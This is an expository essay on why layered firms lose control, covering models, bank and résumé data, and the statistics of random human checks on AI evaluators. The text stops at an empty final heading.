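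Suppose each special order is worth $100 to the owner. The least the assembler would accept for the effort of building one is between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and only he knows the figure. Every order is worth building. If she offers him $100, he always accepts, and she earns nothing. Her best offer is $50, which he accepts half the time, so she earns $25 per order on average. When he would have accepted $20, he gains $30 because she doesn't know his figure. When he needs $60, he turns down an order that was worth building.

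If a manager, paid only on delivery, stands between them and makes the assembler an offer the owner doesn't see, he does best to pass on half of whatever she offers him. Her best offer to him is still $50, so he offers the assembler $25, and the assembler builds only a quarter of the orders. Each further layer of managers halves the assembler's offer again. In the table, each assembler gets one order, and the firm must also spend $5 per order on a workbench, whether or not the assembler accepts the offer.

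| Layers | Assemblers | Offer to the assembler | Owner's average profit per order | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | $50.00 | $20.00 | $100 |
| 3 | 25 | $25.00 | $7.50 | $188 |
| 4 | 125 | $12.50 | $1.25 | $156 |
| 5 | 625 | $6.25 | −$1.88 | −$1,172 |

The owner should stop at three layers. McAfee and McMillan find more generally that the inefficiency depends on the hierarchy's length and on how strongly demand responds to price, and that the cost of operating the hierarchy limits the firm's size.

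Surprise visits do not help the owner here, because an assembler who turns down an order is not shirking. She could find him idle at his bench and still not know whether the order would have cost him $20 or $60. If a check could reveal that figure, she could offer him exactly that amount, and the extra layers would do no harm. The size limit therefore depends on subordinates knowing something that checks cannot reveal.

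The result in the example also depends on how managers get paid. A manager could pay the owner $25 in advance for the right to collect the full $100 on delivery. He would then offer the assembler $50, as the owner would have, and break even on average. The owner would earn the same $25 as without him, before the cost of the bench, so adding a layer would cost her nothing. This is Tirole's solution of selling the firm to the supervisor, and it likewise fails when managers dislike risk. It also fails if they lack the money, which is likely near the top of a large firm, where a manager would have to buy the output of thousands of people.

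## Limits to size that do not come from shirking

A firm might stop growing even if everyone in it worked hard and hid nothing. In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase asked, "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" *Diseconomies of Scale*, a paper on the website of the company Tellusant, quotes him and argues against two simple answers. If size were a great advantage, small firms would have disappeared. If each industry had one best firm size, a growing economy would split into more and more firms of that size. Neither has happened, and the mix of large and small firms has changed little for most of the last century.

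Williamson later made the question harder with an argument that Holmstrom and Tirole retell. Suppose the bicycle owner buys a company that makes locks. She leaves it to run as before and interferes only when that is obviously profitable, such as to make the locks fit her frames. Economists call this selective intervention. The merged firm should do at least as well as the two did apart, so she could keep buying companies until she owned everything. No one owns everything, so something must stop her from leaving the lock company as it was, or from interfering only when it helps.

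Some explanations imply a limit only on the number of layers, so a firm can still grow by adding units side by side. Others imply a limit on total size, however flat the firm is.

### Scarce managers

Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, started from the fact that some people are better at running a business than others. He used this to work out who becomes a manager, who becomes an employee, and how many workers each manager gets.

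Suppose a firm's revenue is proportional to its manager's talent times N^0.8, where N is the number of workers. Each extra worker adds less than the last because the manager's talent is spread over more people. She earns the most by hiring until wages take 80% of revenue, so if workers earn $900 a week, she keeps $225 a week for each of them. Someone whose best firm size is under four workers would earn more as an employee. A manager with 10% more talent does best with 61% more workers (1.1^5 is 1.61) and earns 61% more.

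This explains why large and small firms exist side by side. But the economist Luis Garicano points out that the model predicts the full range of firm sizes only if we specify how talent varies, and talent is hard to measure. The shape of the formula has better support, because firms' growth rates tend not to depend on their size, and Lucas showed that his model fits this pattern only if N enters as a power, as it does here.

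Lucas's theory limits a firm's total size and doesn't involve layers. Random checks would help if the manager spends much of her week watching people, since she could hand that work to supervisors and run a larger firm. They would not help her decide which bicycles to build. Holmstrom and Tirole object that theories of this kind leave out the costs of selective intervention. For example, Lucas's theory gives no reason for either business to do worse if a talented manager buys a rival's firm and leaves the rival in charge.

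### News that takes time to reach the top

In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) treated managers as processors of limited capacity. He judged an organization by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to turn information into a decision.

Suppose the bicycle firm sells through its own shops and sets one production figure for all of them. A manager can add up ten reports a day. Sales drift independently in each shop, and each day of delay costs $20 per shop per week in unsold or missing bicycles. With ten shops, the owner sets production using sales figures that are one day old. With 100, ten managers each add up ten reports and she adds their totals the next day, so the figures are two days old. If each shop makes $70 a week before these losses, weekly profit per shop, excluding managers' pay, is $50 with ten shops, $30 with 100 and $10 with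 1,000. With 10,000 shops, the firm loses $10 a week on each. A hundred separate firms with ten shops each would together make five times as much as one firm with 1,000 shops.

The large firm could copy the small ones by letting each group of ten shops set its own production. Van Zandt and Radner (1999) argue in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* that a firm that copied small firms in every respect would be several small firms. If the owner wants one decision for all the shops, somebody has to combine the groups' forecasts, which takes time, so the decision rests on older news. This answers Williamson's puzzle, at least for firms that have to make such joint decisions. Van Zandt and Radner also studied firms that pay for information but can process it instantly. Under the same assumptions about demand, copying works for them, and large firms do as well as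 small ones.

But delay doesn't always limit size. The owner can combine old totals with a few fresh reports. If the same weather affects sales in every shop, she learns nearly as much from ten fresh reports as from a thousand. When shops' sales vary independently, unexpected changes also partly cancel out in the total. In one case that Van Zandt and Radner analyse, only these advantages matter and larger firms always do better.

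Layers can reduce delay as well as cause it, because managers can read reports at the same time. Bolton and Dewatripont (1994) assume that people absorb information faster when they specialize in one type of it. They find that a manager should delegate to subordinates only when overloaded. In Timothy Van Zandt's *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, lower offices make some of the decisions, which allows a larger hierarchy. But once the hierarchy is large enough, the top office's work is worth less than its staff cost. In this theory, total size is therefore limited, and unannounced checks do not raise the limit, just as they do not shorten the planning delays in Keren and Levhari's firm.

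### Hard problems and specialists

Chen and Suen's model, in which workers pass problems up to their bosses, belongs to a family of theories that Garicano began in 2000. According to *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025), workers in these theories learn to solve common problems and managers learn to solve rarer ones. Having managers saves the firm from training everyone to solve every problem, but managers cost money to train and don't produce anything themselves.

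In a hypothetical repair workshop, a mechanic earns $900 a week and works on 40 bicycles, each of which brings in $40 if he can fix it. Nine bicycles in ten have common faults, and training someone to fix these costs $100 a week. Training for the rare faults costs another $300 a week. A specialist who can fix every fault needs an hour for each bicycle that a mechanic passes to her. Ten mechanics together pass on 40 a week, which fills her time.

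| Arrangement | Weekly revenue per mechanic | Weekly cost per mechanic | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics learn only common faults | $1,440 | $1,000 | $440 |
| Every mechanic learns everything | $1,600 | $1,300 | $300 |
| One specialist for ten mechanics | $1,600 | $1,130 | $470 |

The extra layer pays because the specialist brings in $160 more per mechanic and costs $130 per mechanic. With five mechanics, she would cost $260 per mechanic, so the workshop would be better off without her. She is worth hiring only if there are at least nine. A third layer, for faults that turn up once in a thousand bicycles, would need a much larger workshop.

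The theory therefore explains how many layers a firm should have, but it does not imply a limit on the firm's size. A company with 1,000 mechanics and 100 specialists could make the same profit per mechanic as a company with ten mechanics and one specialist. Checks would not make training cheaper, and they would help only if mechanics passed on easy repairs to save themselves effort.

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that the cost of coordinating specialists often limits how finely people divide their work. Suppose each doubling of a team raises its members' output by 10% because they specialize more, but each additional member reduces everyone else's output by 2% of what a lone worker produces, through meetings and misunderstandings. Output per person is 100 for someone working alone, 115 in a team of four, 119 in a team of eight, 116 in a team of 16 and 99 in a team of 32. These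 losses limit the size of a team, but a firm can have many teams. Becker and Murphy also counted shirking by team members as a coordination cost, so better checks would reduce that part of the cost and allow larger teams.

### Knowledge that does not fit in a report

A loan officer in a small town may know that a baker is honest and that her customers are loyal. The economist Jeremy Stein calls this soft information, because the officer can't credibly pass it on to someone who has never met the baker. Her audited accounts are hard information, which anyone can read.

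A loan officer who makes his own lending decisions has reason to get to know his borrowers. In a large bank he has less reason to do so, because head office cannot tell a well-founded recommendation from a hopeful one and may lend the money elsewhere. Stein concludes that soft information favours small firms with a single manager and, among firms of the same size, those with fewer layers. If people can turn the information into hard facts without extra effort, large firms with many layers have the advantage. The theory therefore implies limits on both layers and total size. It also suggests why selective intervention fails, since the officer's effort depends on who controls the money, even if head office rarely overrules him.

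Stein's example is bank mergers. When large banks buy small ones, lending to small businesses falls markedly, as the theory predicts if such lending relies on soft information. But large banks might also prefer big loans because a small loan takes almost as much paperwork.

Better checking would solve only part of this problem. Head office can learn from a surprise visit whether the officer has met the baker, but not whether he judged her correctly. It could instead count how many of his loans go unpaid, but it would need many loans and several years to tell good judgment from luck.

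### The power to interfere

Around 1990, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts offered a more direct answer to Williamson's puzzle. A boss who can interfere gives her subordinates a reason to lobby her. Suppose the bicycle owner buys ten workshops and keeps the right to move money between them. If each workshop's manager spends half a day a week arguing for a bigger budget, she loses as much work as one full-time manager does, even if she never moves any money. When the workshops were independent, their managers had nobody to lobby. She could refuse to listen, but then she would miss the cases where moving money would help.

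Lobbying does not necessarily get worse as a firm grows. If it always takes a tenth of managers' time, it rules out mergers with small gains, but a firm of any size can still make profitable ones. Lobbying would limit size if managers lobbied harder when they had more rivals for the same budget. Checks could discourage false claims, but a manager with a good case would still spend time making it.

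Dessein and Holden (2021), in *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents*, consider a boss who interferes because she enjoys making decisions. In their example, a university president, the dean of the business school and the chair of its economics division have to hire a professor. The chair always knows enough to choose well but mainly cares about her own division. The dean mainly cares about the business school. The president cares about the whole university, but she and the dean often know too little about the field.

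Suppose the president and the dean each know enough to make an informed choice 40% of the time, and an uninformed choice costs $10,000. A choice by the dean costs the president $2,000 because the dean favours his own school, and a choice by the chair costs the president $8,000. The chair's choice costs the dean only $2,000 because the dean's aims are closer to the chair's. The president and the dean each value making the decision at $5,000.

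An uninformed dean loses $2,000 by delegating to the chair and $5,000 by deciding himself, after counting the pleasure of deciding, so he delegates. An uninformed president expects a 60% chance that the dean will know too little and pass the decision on. Delegating would therefore cost her $5,600 on average, compared with $5,000 for deciding herself, so she keeps the decision.

The university then loses an average of $6,000 per hire, compared with $5,600 if the business school hired independently. The loss would be only $3,360 if the president delegated whenever she knew too little, which would make her useful. Dessein and Holden find that hoarding tends to be worst at the top of a hierarchy. Under certain conditions, the top layers are therefore the first to be removed as managers become more power-hungry. Removing the top layer splits the firm into separate firms, whereas removing a middle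 layer only flattens it, so in this theory hoarding limits both the number of layers and the firm's total size.

Dessein and Holden cite laboratory experiments in which people valued the right to decide at about 17% of the money at stake, or gave up 8 to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control. Dessein and Holden also report that manufacturers delegate less in countries whose culture accepts hierarchy more readily. But countries differ in many other ways, and the measure of culture comes from surveys of IBM employees in the 1970s.

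Checks play no part in Dessein and Holden's model, because managers do not respond to money and no contract can oblige them to delegate. In a real firm, a superior might penalize managers who keep decisions they know too little about. That could work for a dean, but nobody in the hierarchy checks the person at the top. The owner in Calvo and Wellisz's firm keeps the profit, which should discourage her from hoarding decisions. The experiments suggest that profit is not always enough, since people gave up their own money to stay in control.

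### What cheaper information would change

According to Ewens and Giroud, models of hierarchy commonly predict that firms need fewer layers when knowledge and information processing become cheaper. In the repair workshop, the effect depends on what becomes cheaper. If a diagnostic app cut the extra cost of training for rare faults from $300 to $100, the workshop would make $500 per mechanic by training everyone and $490 with a specialist, so it would drop the layer. If video calls halved the time the specialist needs for each bicycle, she could help twenty mechanics. The workshop would then make $535 per mechanic and have a stronger reason to keep her.

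The same technology can also make a firm larger or smaller. If software let managers add up 100 reports a day instead of ten, the firm with 10,000 shops would base its decisions on figures two days old instead of four, and would make $30 per shop instead of losing $10. But if customers' tastes changed twice as fast, each day of delay would cost $40 per shop, and the firm would again lose $10 per shop. Van Zandt finds that the best hierarchies become smaller as their environment changes faster.

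The table gives the predictions that follow from each explanation, some of them extensions of the examples above.

| Explanation | What becomes cheaper or better | Layers | Size of the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce talent | Information that lets a manager run more | No prediction | Larger under the best managers |
| Delay | Adding up reports | Fewer at a given size | Larger, unless markets also speed up |
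| Hard problems | Training | Fewer | No clear change |
| Hard problems | Asking a specialist | The same or more | No clear change |
| Soft information | Turning it into hard facts | More | Larger |
| Lobbying | Checking managers' claims | No prediction | Larger, if lobbying falls |
| Hoarded decisions | Information at the top | Top layers become more useful | Larger |

Van Zandt and Radner cite a 1994 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that linked information technology to smaller firms. This seems to contradict the prediction from delay, but Van Zandt and Radner suggest that better technology also speeds up a firm's competitors. A 1998 study found that firms with more demand for information technology also tend to decentralize decisions. Both results are correlations, and firms in fast-changing markets may choose both to use more information technology and to decentralize. Evidence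 on layers is scarce, though Ewens and Giroud find that companies reduced their layers after adopting AI.

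## What data on layered organizations show

A firm with many layers can perform worse than its owner expects because people shirk, because information gets lost between layers, or because managers cost money without producing anything themselves. Unannounced checks mainly help with shirking, but most data on real organizations combine these losses, and only a few studies let us tell them apart.

### Watching people or counting results

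In 1978, the management scholar William Ouchi published a study of control loss based on 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments. He distinguished behavior control, which means watching how subordinates work, from output control, which means measuring what they produce. Output control passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, while behavior control hardly passed from one level to the next.

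In the bicycle firm, this would mean that if the owner judges her managers by the number of wheels that customers return, the managers judge their supervisors the same way, and so on down. But how closely she watches a manager would not predict how closely he watches his supervisors. Ouchi argued that this is because behavior control depends on local conditions. His earlier research on employees at five levels had found that managers watch people when they understand the work well enough to instruct them, and measure output when they need to show evidence of good performance.

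This fits badly with the Calvo and Wellisz chain, in which a supervisor watches his people because someone watches him. If spans stay the same, close supervision at the top should lead to close supervision further down, but Ouchi found almost no sign of that. However, his data describe how managers supervise, not how hard anyone works. An unwatched supervisor may still watch his welders closely because welding requires it, in which case the firm loses no effort at that step. Questionnaires also record what people believe about supervision, which may differ from what happens.

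### A bank that added managers by rule

Firms choose how many layers to have, so comparing tall organizations with flat ones is a poor way to learn what layers do. In *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, Skrastins and Vig (2019) studied a state-owned Indian bank that used a fixed rule to set the number of layers in each branch. The bank had about 2,000 branches, and the study covered 1999 to 2006. In the simplest branches, the manager dealt with borrowers himself. In the most hierarchical, junior managers worked under a senior manager, who worked under a chief manager. A branch moved up a level and got a more senior head if its loans and deposits stayed above a set amount for two years, and it moved down if they stayed below. About 500 branches changed level.

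A more senior head could also approve larger loans, which would confuse the comparison. Skrastins and Vig therefore focused on loans of under 500,000 rupees (about $11,000) to new individual borrowers. A junior manager could approve these before and after the upgrade, but afterwards a superior in the branch could overrule him.

They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each reorganized branch with the change over the same period in branches that stayed at the same level. A bad harvest across a whole district would hurt both kinds of branch, so the comparison would cancel out its effect. Before the upgrades, the two groups had followed similar trends, so the branches that moved up were probably not already in trouble.

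The table shows the effect of one extra level. A loan counts as late if the borrower fell at least 60 days behind within a year.

| | Small loans | All loans to individuals |
|---|---|---|
| New lending | −9.9% | No clear change |
| Share of lending that was late | +1.4 points | +1.3 points |
| Return on loans | −1.0 point | −0.4 points |
| Spread of loan sizes (interquartile range) | −12.3% | −9.2% |

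The share of small lending that was late rose by about 30% from its normal 4.2%, and the bank's return on small lending fell by about 15% from its normal 7.0%. Part of the fall in lending may be due to borrowers who went to other banks. Where the branch had no competitor within eight to ten kilometres, new lending did not fall, although more of it still went bad.

A simple comparison of branches would have given the opposite result. The most hierarchical branches had about half as much late lending as the simplest ones (2.4% against 4.6%) and higher returns (7.8% against 6.6%). But they were more often in large cities, and their advantage in returns disappeared when only city branches were compared.

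The damage was also greater at the second step. Moving from the first level to the second cut new lending by about 6%, and moving from the second to the third cut it by about 20%. The fall in returns roughly doubled. Skrastins and Vig connect this with Williamson, but his model assumes the same proportional loss at every step. The bank therefore did worse than the model predicts, though two steps are too few to establish a trend.

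These figures give a rough idea of how large control losses might be. If the bicycle owner lost 14% of control at each step, as the bank lost 14% of its return on small loans, she would stop at about six layers under Williamson's formula. The bank's loss on all loans was nearer 6%, which would raise the limit to about fourteen layers. Neither figure is a forecast, because a return on loans doesn't measure the share of an owner's intentions that survives. But they suggest that control losses are large enough to matter, at least in banking.

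These findings don't show that the bank made a mistake. Because branches approved larger loans themselves, regional offices had more time for other work. The bank became more profitable over these years and opened branches in 43 districts where it previously had none. Skrastins and Vig do not attribute these gains to the upgrades because they had no similar bank for comparison.

### Lost information or less effort

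After an upgrade, the bank's loan sizes became more alike, even when Skrastins and Vig allowed for differences such as collateral and maturity. This is the best clue to what went wrong. If two shopkeepers have identical accounts but only one is reliable, an officer who knows them both will lend more to the reliable one, while an officer who has only the accounts will lend them the same amount.

Larger loans changed in the opposite direction. Before an upgrade, the branch had to send applications for these loans to a regional or higher office, which took about two months to decide, compared with ten days inside the branch. Once the head of the branch could decide, the branch was about a fifth more likely to make such a loan in a given quarter, and the terms varied more from borrower to borrower. The results fit better with the idea that loans go well when the person who decides is close to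 the borrower than with the idea that staff became lazier, which should have hurt both kinds of loan.

Shirking is also an unlikely explanation because the upgrade added a supervisor. The bank still held managers responsible for bad loans for up to three years after they moved to another branch, so they had the same reasons to be careful. A new manager's unfamiliarity with the town was not the problem either, because lending and repayment stayed about the same when the bank replaced a manager without changing the branch's level.

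The bank already had records on repeat borrowers, so an extra layer should have done less harm in lending to them. The evidence for this is mixed. Lending to them did not fall, and late payments rose by an amount small enough to be chance, but the return on their loans fell.

Lost information and lost effort are hard to separate completely. In Stein's theory of soft information, a junior manager whose boss may overrule him has less reason to get to know his borrowers, so both effort and information are lost. Skrastins and Vig say they cannot distinguish information that was lost on the way up from information that nobody collected.

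In the most corrupt states, the extra layer seems to have helped. A survey by the anti-corruption group Transparency International found that the share of people who had paid a bribe for banking services ranged from 1.2% in West Bengal to 39.2% in Bihar. Most of those who paid did so to get a loan. The estimates imply that an extra level cut the return on loans by about 2.3 points where bribery was rarest, made no difference where about a quarter of people paid bribes, and raised the return by about 1.2 points in Bihar.

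This is what one would expect if a supervisor both discourages dishonesty and interferes with good judgment. Where officers take bribes for loans, a supervisor who can overrule them is worth having despite the information lost. The Bihar figure depends on the effect changing linearly with bribery, and corrupt states differ from others in many ways besides corruption. But the pattern supports the idea behind Calvo and Wellisz's model of the firm, that supervision can be worthwhile when people would otherwise misbehave.

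In 2009, José Liberti and Atif Mian studied hierarchical distance inside a lender, using loan applications in Argentina that could go through up to five levels of approval. Skrastins and Vig report that Liberti and Mian found more hierarchical structures rely more on objective information and less on subjective information, as Stein's theory predicts. A similar cause may explain Ouchi's finding that measurements of output pass between levels better than direct observations do. Still, relying on figures may be wise if loan officers can be bribed to give favorable impressions.

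### Counting layers from résumés

Hardly any company publishes a full organization chart, so Ewens and Giroud inferred the layers of 3,128 listed American companies from the online résumés of about seven million employees, covering 2016 to 2023. Their method ranks jobs by the order in which people hold them. If many résumés at the bicycle firm go from assembler to team leader and few go the other way, team leader ranks higher. If people move between team leader and quality inspector in both directions, the method cannot rank the two with confidence and puts them in the same layer.

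The average company had about ten layers and the median company eight. Ewens and Giroud tested the method on an investment bank with a well-known career ladder, and it put the bank's analysts, associates, directors and presidents in the right order. For the median company, though, the résumés covered only about half of the workforce.

These layers are steps in a career and need not be levels of supervision. If they were, a firm with eight layers and the median workforce of about 700 people would average only 2.4 subordinates per boss, well below the usual 4 to 10. The tallest company in the data, with 45 layers, would average fewer than two even if it had 1.5 million employees, the largest workforce in the sample. Some layers must therefore separate people who do not supervise one another, such as junior and senior engineers on the same team.

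Ewens and Giroud compared companies of similar size in the same industry and year. In their estimates, a company with twice as many layers has a return on assets 1.6 points higher. Its overhead (selling, general and administrative expenses) is higher by 5.6% of its assets. Its revenue per employee is about 20% lower than average, as one would expect if more of its staff are managers. This overhead also includes costs such as advertising, so it does not measure the cost of management alone.

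Ewens and Giroud warn that their results are correlations, so the higher profits do not show that adding layers makes a company more profitable. Profitable companies can afford more managers, and well-run companies may have both higher profits and more layers. Similar comparisons were misleading at the Indian bank, where the most hierarchical branches also looked best until Skrastins and Vig examined what happened when a branch gained a level.

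These figures also do not test whether overhead limits size. They compare firms of about the same size but different shapes, whereas Beckmann argued that managers' cost stays roughly in proportion as a firm grows.

Chief executives earn about 29% more in companies with twice as many layers. Calvo and Wellisz's model predicts higher pay at the top of firms with more layers, but so do theories in which promotions are prizes or senior managers need rarer skills.

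Ewens and Giroud found that companies flattened after adopting AI. They compared each company with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between companies, and measured adoption mainly by the share of a company's job advertisements that were for AI work. A ten-point rise in that share went with about 6% fewer layers, or about half a layer for a company with eight. The estimate is statistically weak, partly because only 18% of companies changed their number of layers. Something else might also explain the link, such as a new chief executive who hires AI specialists and cuts middle management in the same year. The data end in 2023, so they cover little of the period in which companies have used large language models.

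### Comparing whole companies

Canbäck, Samouel and Price (2006) reached a less favourable view of layers in an older study, *Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance?* They analysed 1998 data on 784 American manufacturers with sales above $500 million. They counted the levels in each company's hierarchy from sources such as annual reports and organization charts, and used the count as a proxy for how far communication gets distorted. They used other proxies for other problems of bureaucracy, such as a company's age for its managers' isolation from the market.

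They then estimated how size relates to these costs and to economies of scale, and how both of those relate to growth and profit. Larger companies had more of the costs, which reduced growth and profit, while economies of scale increased them. The two effects tend to cancel out, so size alone has no strong visible relationship with performance. This could explain why some comparisons make tall firms look healthy.

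But a count of levels cannot show that distorted messages caused the harm. If a company with nine levels does worse than one with six, its supervisors might be shirking, its salaries might be too high or its decisions might be slow. The figures also cover only 1998, so a company in trouble may have added its levels during an earlier failed expansion.

Canbäck and colleagues also describe a 1990 study by Brown, Hamilton and Medoff, which found that large firms paid 10 to 15% more than small ones, after allowing for skills and unions. An employer who checks less often has to pay more to prevent shirking, so the premium might reflect thinner supervision. But in Calvo and Wellisz's model, production workers get the same checks and pay whatever the firm's size, and in Qian's model their pay falls as the firm grows. The premium fits neither model well, and Brown and colleagues did not settle its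 cause.

The other body of research compares companies split into divisions, each responsible for its own products, with companies organized by function, such as manufacturing and sales. Armour and Teece found in 1978 that divisional petrochemical companies earned a return on shareholders' equity about two percentage points higher than functional ones between 1955 and 1968. Head office can judge a division by its profit, which is a form of output control, so Ouchi's results may help explain the advantage. The advantage may also reflect better managers adopting the new structure sooner.

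A 2015 study of French firms by Lorenzo Caliendo, Ferdinando Monte and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg used official occupation codes to sort employees into at most four layers. It treated a layer as a group of people with similar knowledge and authority, so a single layer can include several levels of bosses. The four French layers are therefore not comparable with the ten in the American résumés.

Their theory, in which managers solve the problems that workers cannot, predicts that firms add layers when demand grows. Ewens and Giroud tested this on drug companies, whose layers increased by about 3 to 4% relative to other companies after Covid-19 began. For companies with eight layers, that is equivalent to about one in three or four adding a layer. The increase remained after they adjusted for growth in staff. This supports the idea that firms add layers to handle harder or larger jobs, but it does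 not show whether the added layers weakened control.

### How often anyone checks

Ewens and Giroud list sixteen studies of hierarchy and what each measured. Most counted layers. Others counted a boss's subordinates, the steps between a job and the top, or the levels at which a lender approves loans. None measured how often people in each layer face a check, or whether they can tell when one is coming.

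Suppose two bicycle firms each have four layers and spans of five. Supervisors in one test wheels at random moments all week, while those in the other walk round at ten every morning. Under Calvo and Wellisz's argument, the first firm has no size limit and the second may have one, but the two would look identical in all of these datasets. The span of control is a poor substitute for the missing figure, the chance of a check. A span of s implies a chance of 1/s only if supervisors spend their time checking, and a supervisor of five who sits in meetings all day may check less than a supervisor of ten who does not.

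The data on the Indian bank have the same gap. Skrastins and Vig knew that a senior manager could overrule a junior one, but their data do not show how many loan files the senior manager reread or whether the junior manager knew which ones would be picked. A bank that logs who opens each file, and when, could supply this information. Combined with late-payment records, these logs would show whether branches with more layers lose less when the rereading is hard to predict.

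## Random human checks for measuring AI evaluators

Layers of AI evaluators are easier to study than layers of bank managers, because software can store every verdict for people to check later. A typical example is *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models respect research integrity when users frame their requests deceptively. Two AI evaluators, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, each judged 21,600 responses. Three people re-judged 1,000 of them, 200 for each of five ways of framing the request. GPT-5.5 matched the majority of the three on 90.8% of those it had judged, and Claude on 91.5%.

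Random human checks of AI evaluators serve only to estimate how often the evaluators are wrong, unlike the checks in the Calvo and Wellisz firm. The quality of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and how people choose it.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose an AI evaluator gets a share e of its verdicts wrong, and people re-judge k of them at random. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

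√(e(1 − e)/k).

If the evaluator is wrong 5% of the time, 400 checks give a standard error of 1.1 points, so the estimate will usually fall between 3% and 7%. Halving the standard error takes 1,600 checks.

The formula does not include the total number of verdicts, N. The total matters a little if people check a large part of it, because the standard error is then multiplied by √(1 − k/N). With 10,000 verdicts, this lowers the 1.09 points to 1.07. With ten million, it makes no visible difference.

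Detecting rare failures takes many more checks. If the error rate is e, the chance that k checks find no error is (1 − e)^k, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/k. Finding no errors in 400 checks shows only that the error rate is probably below 0.75%. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 judgments, 400 checks miss it two times in three, and people need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of seeing it once. At that rate, an evaluator that makes a million judgments a day would fail this way a thousand times a day.

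Many published checks are much smaller. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), an evaluator agreed with people on 48 (96%) of 50 answers that AI agents had found on the web. With a sample of 50, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. People judged 43 of the 50 answers to be wrong, so an evaluator that rejected everything would have agreed with them 86% of the time.

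Which items humans check matters as much as how many they check. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports a human audit that covered the first rows of each sample instead of a fresh random draw. In one sample, five of the seven real cases of mistreatment were in the first 22 rows, which would happen by chance about one time in 200. The paper states that its agreement figures for that sample are not representative.

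Some teams deliberately pick unrepresentative items. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, tested an evaluator in a system that turns ordinary questions into database queries. They measured agreement using kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.04 on a sample rich in disputed cases and 0.42 on a uniformly random one. The disputed cases helped with diagnosis, since most of the evaluator's false alarms came from one kind of mistake, but only the random sample indicates how well the evaluator does in ordinary use.

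### Correcting many AI verdicts with a few human ones

Human checks can also correct the evaluator's results. Suppose the evaluator passes 80% of 10,000 items, and people re-judge a random 400. The evaluator passed 320 of those 400 but people pass only 296, a difference of 6 percentage points. If the evaluator is equally lenient on the rest, people would pass 80 − 6 = 74% of all the items. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues generalized this method as prediction-powered inference, which gives margins of error that remain valid even if the evaluator is inaccurate.

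The human checks alone give 74% (296 passes out of 400), but the other 9,600 verdicts help when the sample is unusually easy or hard. Suppose the 400 items were easy, so that the evaluator passed 82% of them and people passed 76%. The human checks alone would then give 76%. But the evaluator passed only 80% of all the items, which is evidence that the sample was easy. Subtracting the 6-point gap between the evaluator and people from 80% again gives 74%.

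PPI++, a 2024 refinement, adjusts for only part of that 2-point gap. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), it adjusts for nearly all of the gap when the evaluator is accurate and almost none when the evaluator is useless, in which case the estimate relies on the human checks alone.

An older method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, uses the evaluator's detection rate d and false-alarm rate f. If a share y of the items is bad, the evaluator flags yd + (1 − y)f of them. Solving for y gives

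y = (share flagged − f)/(d − f).

Suppose the evaluator flagged 70 of the 104 items that people failed and 10 of the 296 that they passed, so d is 67.3% and f is 3.4%. It flagged 20% of all items, so the share of bad items is (20 − 3.4)/(67.3 − 3.4), or 26%, and the pass rate is again 74%. The difference d − f also determines how well an inspector deters shirking.

The methods agree here but differ in precision.

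| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's own pass rate | 80% | 0.4 |
| 400 human checks alone | 74% | 2.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 74% | 2.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 74% | 1.7 |
| PPI++ | 74% | 1.6 |

The evaluator's estimate has the smallest standard error but is 6 points off. Prediction-powered inference is as precise here as about 680 human checks alone.

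Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculated how many human reviews a study needs, which depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI ratings predict. If R² is 0.70, 65 human reviews and 2,000 AI ratings are as good as 200 human reviews. However many AI ratings a team adds, it still needs at least 1 − R² of the original human reviews, or 60 in this example. If R² is 0.1, AI ratings barely reduce the number of human reviews needed.

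It also helps to have people review more of the kinds of item that the evaluator judges badly. In one of Kim's examples, R² is 0.8 for half of the items and 0.3 for the other half. The best plan has people review 33 items of the first kind and 61 of the second, or 94 in total, compared with about 101 if they reviewed both kinds at the same rate. The saving never exceeds 13% in the cases Kim examined, and achieving it requires a pilot study to estimate R² for each kind. A badly chosen split can more than double the number of reviews needed.

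In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two AI models' answers. They treated a random tenth of the votes, about 40 to 50 for each pair of models, as the human checks, and used GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5.2 as evaluators. In three of the six cases, intervals computed from the evaluator's verdicts alone never contained the true win rate, though they should have done so 90% of the time. Intervals from PPI++ contained it about as often as they should.

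But those intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, and the usual formula would have given about 25 points from the human votes alone, so the AI verdicts added no precision. Both evaluators were weak at this task, with d − f between 0.14 and 0.46. In simulations with 2,000 items, PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than those of the original method.

These methods have some practical limits. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* sets a minimum of 15 human labels, because prediction-powered inference can do worse than human checks alone when there are very few labels. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most of the methods assume that people do not use earlier results to choose the next item to check, though some recent ones allow it. Human labels can also train the evaluator, but the evaluator will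 probably look better than it is on items it has learned from. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) therefore uses each label either for training or for measuring, and calculates the best split.

### When the human verdicts are wrong

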